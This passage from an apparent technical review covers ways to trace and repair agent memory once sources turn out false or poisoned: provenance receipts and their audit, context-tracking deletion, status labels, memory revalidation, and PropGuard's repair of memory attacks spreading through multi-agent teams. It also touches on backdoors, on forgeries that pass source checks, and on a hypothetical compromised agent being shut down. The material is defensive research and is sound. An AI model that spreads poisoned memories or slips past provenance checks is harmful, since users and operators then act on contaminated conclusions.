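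#### How receipts work, and why some fail

A receipt is a list of support sets that the model writes alongside the artifact. When a source turns out to be bad, software can check the receipts for the whole graph in 1 to 21 milliseconds without rerunning the model.

The model's stated reasons may be wrong, so Choudhary audits the receipts by re-derivation. For each artifact whose receipt mentions deleted evidence, Choudhary gives the model only the surviving evidence and asks five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. The artifact is kept if at least four answers are yes, rejected if at most one is, and otherwise left undecided.

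| Type of artifact and removal | Artifacts affected | Receipt agreed with audit | Receipt wrongly kept artifact | Receipt wrongly deleted artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges, retracted papers | 21 | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| Merges, unsound relationship | 29 | 85% | 12% | 4% |
| Summaries, retracted papers | 7 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Summaries, unsound relationship | 25 | 36% | 64% | 0% |

Seven summaries is a very small sample, so Choudhary ran ten more removals of randomly chosen abstracts. In those removals, receipts wrongly kept 41% of the summaries and 18% of the merges.

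The summaries did badly because of how the software stored their receipts. Suppose a summary has three sentences, the first based on paper A, the second on B and the third on C. The model had to give the evidence for each sentence, so it listed {A}, {B} and {C}. But the software treated each set as enough to support the whole summary. If journals retract A and B, {C} is still intact, so the software keeps all three sentences, although two have lost their support.

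When Choudhary asked for a separate receipt for each sentence, the receipts agreed with the audit 100% of the time after the retractions and 88% of the time after the other removal. The software could then delete only the unsupported sentences, keeping parts of 33 of the 35 affected summaries. But the summaries became choppier, with 857 sentences averaging seven words instead of 181 averaging sixteen, which may make them less useful.

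#### Results and costs

| Repair | Contaminated queries: retracted papers | Contaminated queries: unsound relationship |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 36.8% |
| Delete only direct claims | 28.0% | 36.8% |
| Follow all receipts | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Follow receipts, but delete every affected summary | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The search still returned at least 99.8% of what it would have returned after a perfect cleanup. Most of the improvement came from following receipts, even with faulty ones for summaries, probably because fixed rules produced most of the graph and software can trace those parts exactly. An agent whose memory consists mainly of summaries might benefit much less.

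Choudhary decided to delete the affected summaries after seeing the audit that also determined which results counted as contaminated. A second test is more convincing because the deletion rule was fixed in advance. In that test, deleting the affected summaries reduced the share of contaminated queries in a graph of 150 US Supreme Court opinions from 15.7% and 4.7% to zero.

The receipts made up about a quarter of the text the model produced while building the graph, which would have cost about 30 cents at the listed price. The audit requires more model runs, but operators need to do it only once for each combination of model, instructions and artifact type.

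The audit can't show whether the surviving sources support a conclusion, because the model may fill gaps with what it learned in training. If its training data included one of the retracted papers, it might reach that paper's conclusion again without the abstract. Choudhary found a sign of this when the audit's questions about merges left out the earlier decision. The model approved more merges, apparently judging by how the names looked and what it already knew.

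### Other ways to follow a bad record

Software can also record what was in a model's context, which doesn't require the model to explain itself. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes DeLLM, a system that does this for chatbots. DeLLM keeps a graph of which earlier messages were in the model's context when it wrote each reply. When a user asks to forget a message, DeLLM deletes that message and every reply written with it in context, then every reply written with any of those replies in context, and so on.

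This is the same cautious assumption that LinEra makes, and it could erase most of a conversation. DeLLM limits the damage by giving the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the user's question. In a test with 100 invented people, DeLLM answered 2.5% of questions about deleted facts and every question about the other facts. A chatbot with no memory, the never-exposed control, answered at most 1.7% of the questions about deleted facts, while an ordinary chatbot that users had merely asked to forget them answered at least 96%.

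The shorter context lowered the chatbot's accuracy in one set of long conversations, from 84% to 79% with one model and from 76% to 69% with another. DeLLM also misses links between the user's own messages. If a user asks it to forget that they live in Paris, it may keep their message about running beside the Seine.

#### Marking records instead of deleting them

Outdated records can still be useful for questions about the past, so PACMI, a system by Wang, Liu and colleagues, keeps them and labels each record "active", "needs verification", "historical only" or "superseded". If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the old address is labelled "superseded", and a restaurant suggestion based on it needs checking.

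In a test with 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors, compared with 29 for the best of the other methods. When it didn't pass the labels on to dependent records, it made 11 errors, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Checking each question for an outdated assumption helped more. Without that check, PACMI got 50 of 100 such questions wrong instead of 3.

The test may have been too small to show the value of following dependencies. Each case had only six old records, and the model usually saw the new evidence regardless of how those records were labelled. Wang, Liu and colleagues also supplied the links between old records by hand, but a deployed agent would have to infer them.

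#### Following links all the way

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract the links between claims in a conversation and ordinary software to track which claims still stand. In 64 cases where the links were already known, checking only for conclusions that used the withdrawn claim directly found every affected conclusion in 13 cases. Following the links all the way did so in all 64. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it saw only the relevant chain, so the software's advantages are reliability and speed, with answers in less than a microsecond.

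The guarantee covers only links that the language model extracted. In a conversation written for the study, models given the same instructions scored from 0.59 to 0.91 out of 1 at classifying what each speaker was doing. The software also flags every conclusion with a recorded link to the withdrawn claim. If the agent had recorded both X and Y as reasons for Z, the software would flag Z after X was withdrawn, even though Y alone is enough to support Z.

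#### Checking memories before an agent uses them again

An agent that returns to a team after a break may also have some memories that are out of date. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent's saved memories with what has changed since it left. A language model looks for changes that may undermine a memory, even if nobody has said the memory is wrong, and then checks each possible conflict. The agent gets back only the memories that pass.

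In one set of tests, TRACE kept 92.6% to 98.3% of the valid information and rejected 98.4% to 99.5% of the invalid information, depending on the model. Restoring the agent's entire memory would have kept the invalid information too, and starting with an empty memory would have lost the valid information. When changes were only implied, as in Chao and colleagues' broken-leg example, TRACE raised accuracy by 18.5 to 27.5 percentage points over the best alternative in the main comparison.

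TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the lower-token methods and gave no consistent benefit when the new records explicitly replaced the old ones. In a smaller comparison, Chao and colleagues' memory system was more accurate than TRACE (80.6% against 58.9%) but used four times as many tokens. TRACE checks where a memory came from but not whether the source told the truth, so a forgery from an authorised source could pass.

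#### Running the affected steps again

When several agents have already acted on a false message, deleting it leaves their replies in place. *PropGuard* corrects the source and reruns what followed, without being told where the attack began. It represents each agent in each round as a point in a network, with links for messages and for the agent's own earlier state. A small model picks the three most suspicious points. A second model follows the links from these points through messages, memories and tool results. A third classifies which points are harmful and finds the earliest ones. PropGuard repairs those, for example by cleaning a memory, and has the agents redo every later step that depended on them.

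In tests on teams of agents with randomly chosen communication links, PropGuard reduced the share of agents compromised by attacks through memory from 45.7% to 7.7%. It also raised the share of tasks on which the team as a whole withstood the attack from 53.3% to 93.3%. Cutting off the harmful points instead of repairing them and rerunning later steps gave 11.3% and 85.0%. Much of the benefit therefore came from finding the attack, and rerunning the later steps added to it. The main comparison doesn't include a team that was never attacked, so some of the remaining failures may be ordinary mistakes.

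In one memory attack, PropGuard started its trace from three honest agents that the attackers had influenced. It still found all the real sources, but it also wrongly identified one honest agent as a source and had it redo its reply. Training the model that follows the links took about ten hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

Rerunning steps can't undo actions outside the system, such as a payment, so it is worth preventing agents from accepting weakly supported conclusions. *DEEPREWIND* (2026), by Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, does this for agents that research a question on the web. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, a model estimates how hard it would be to undo. If later evidence contradicts an accepted conclusion, the software withdraws it, marks the plans and drafts that relied on it as outdated, and keeps findings that have other support.

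With GPT-4o, the share of accepted conclusions that later evidence invalidated fell from 31.7% to 13.1%, and the agent took 14% longer to run. The software records dependencies automatically, and if it misses one, withdrawing an item later won't affect the conclusion that depends on it.

### How to check a repair

These results suggest five steps that the battery team's operator could take, after shutting down the compromised researcher agent, to check whether a repair has worked.

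1. Find the descendants. The operator lists everything the agents wrote with the researcher's report in their context, then everything they wrote with those items in their context, and so on. This would find the plan, the approval and the log entry. It can miss copies that the software made without recording them, decisions that people took after reading the plan, and data that the agents never collected because of the report. If anyone used the agents' outputs to train a model, that model belongs on the list too.

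2. Quarantine them. The operator stops the agents from reading anything on the list but keeps it for the investigation. The block has to cover searches, saved contexts and backups. It can miss agents that are still running with the report in their context, which need a restart. It also temporarily removes good conclusions, so someone has to decide which work can wait. Hiding only the original report isn't enough, as Shen and colleagues found, once an agent has stored a decision based on it.

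3. Re-derive the conclusions. The operator asks an agent to decide about the batteries again, several times, using only the surviving evidence. The prompt shouldn't reveal the old answer. This step can miss a surviving document whose author had copied the false report, or a claim that the model remembers from training. Five attempts are also few. If a model would reach a conclusion exactly half the time, Choudhary's rule would still give a definite verdict in 37.5% of audits, split equally between keeping and deleting it.

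4. Compare the result with a never-exposed control. Unlike the researchers behind AfterDeleteBench, the battery team's operator can only approximate one, by giving the same tasks to a new team that has the original documents but none of the old team's memories. The control is misleading if the researcher influenced which documents the company collected. A small test can also miss rare failures. If something goes wrong 1% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that it won't happen once in 300 independent tests.

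5. Test behaviour as well as storage. A search of the memory may miss the report's influence on a plan that never mentions the fire test, such as the missing sprinklers. Asking the agents to plan another warehouse could reveal it. But behaviour tests can miss a false record that the agents' search happened not to return, and that a differently worded request would bring back. They will also miss a backdoor if nobody tries its trigger.

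The tests should include tasks that the repaired system ought to do well, because a system that has lost everything would pass a test for contamination. Something similar nearly happened in Choudhary's study. A message about a usage limit got into the store of saved model answers, and the software used it as the reply to 1,123 prompts. Two of the resulting graphs were empty, but a check for empty graphs caught the problem before either entered the results.
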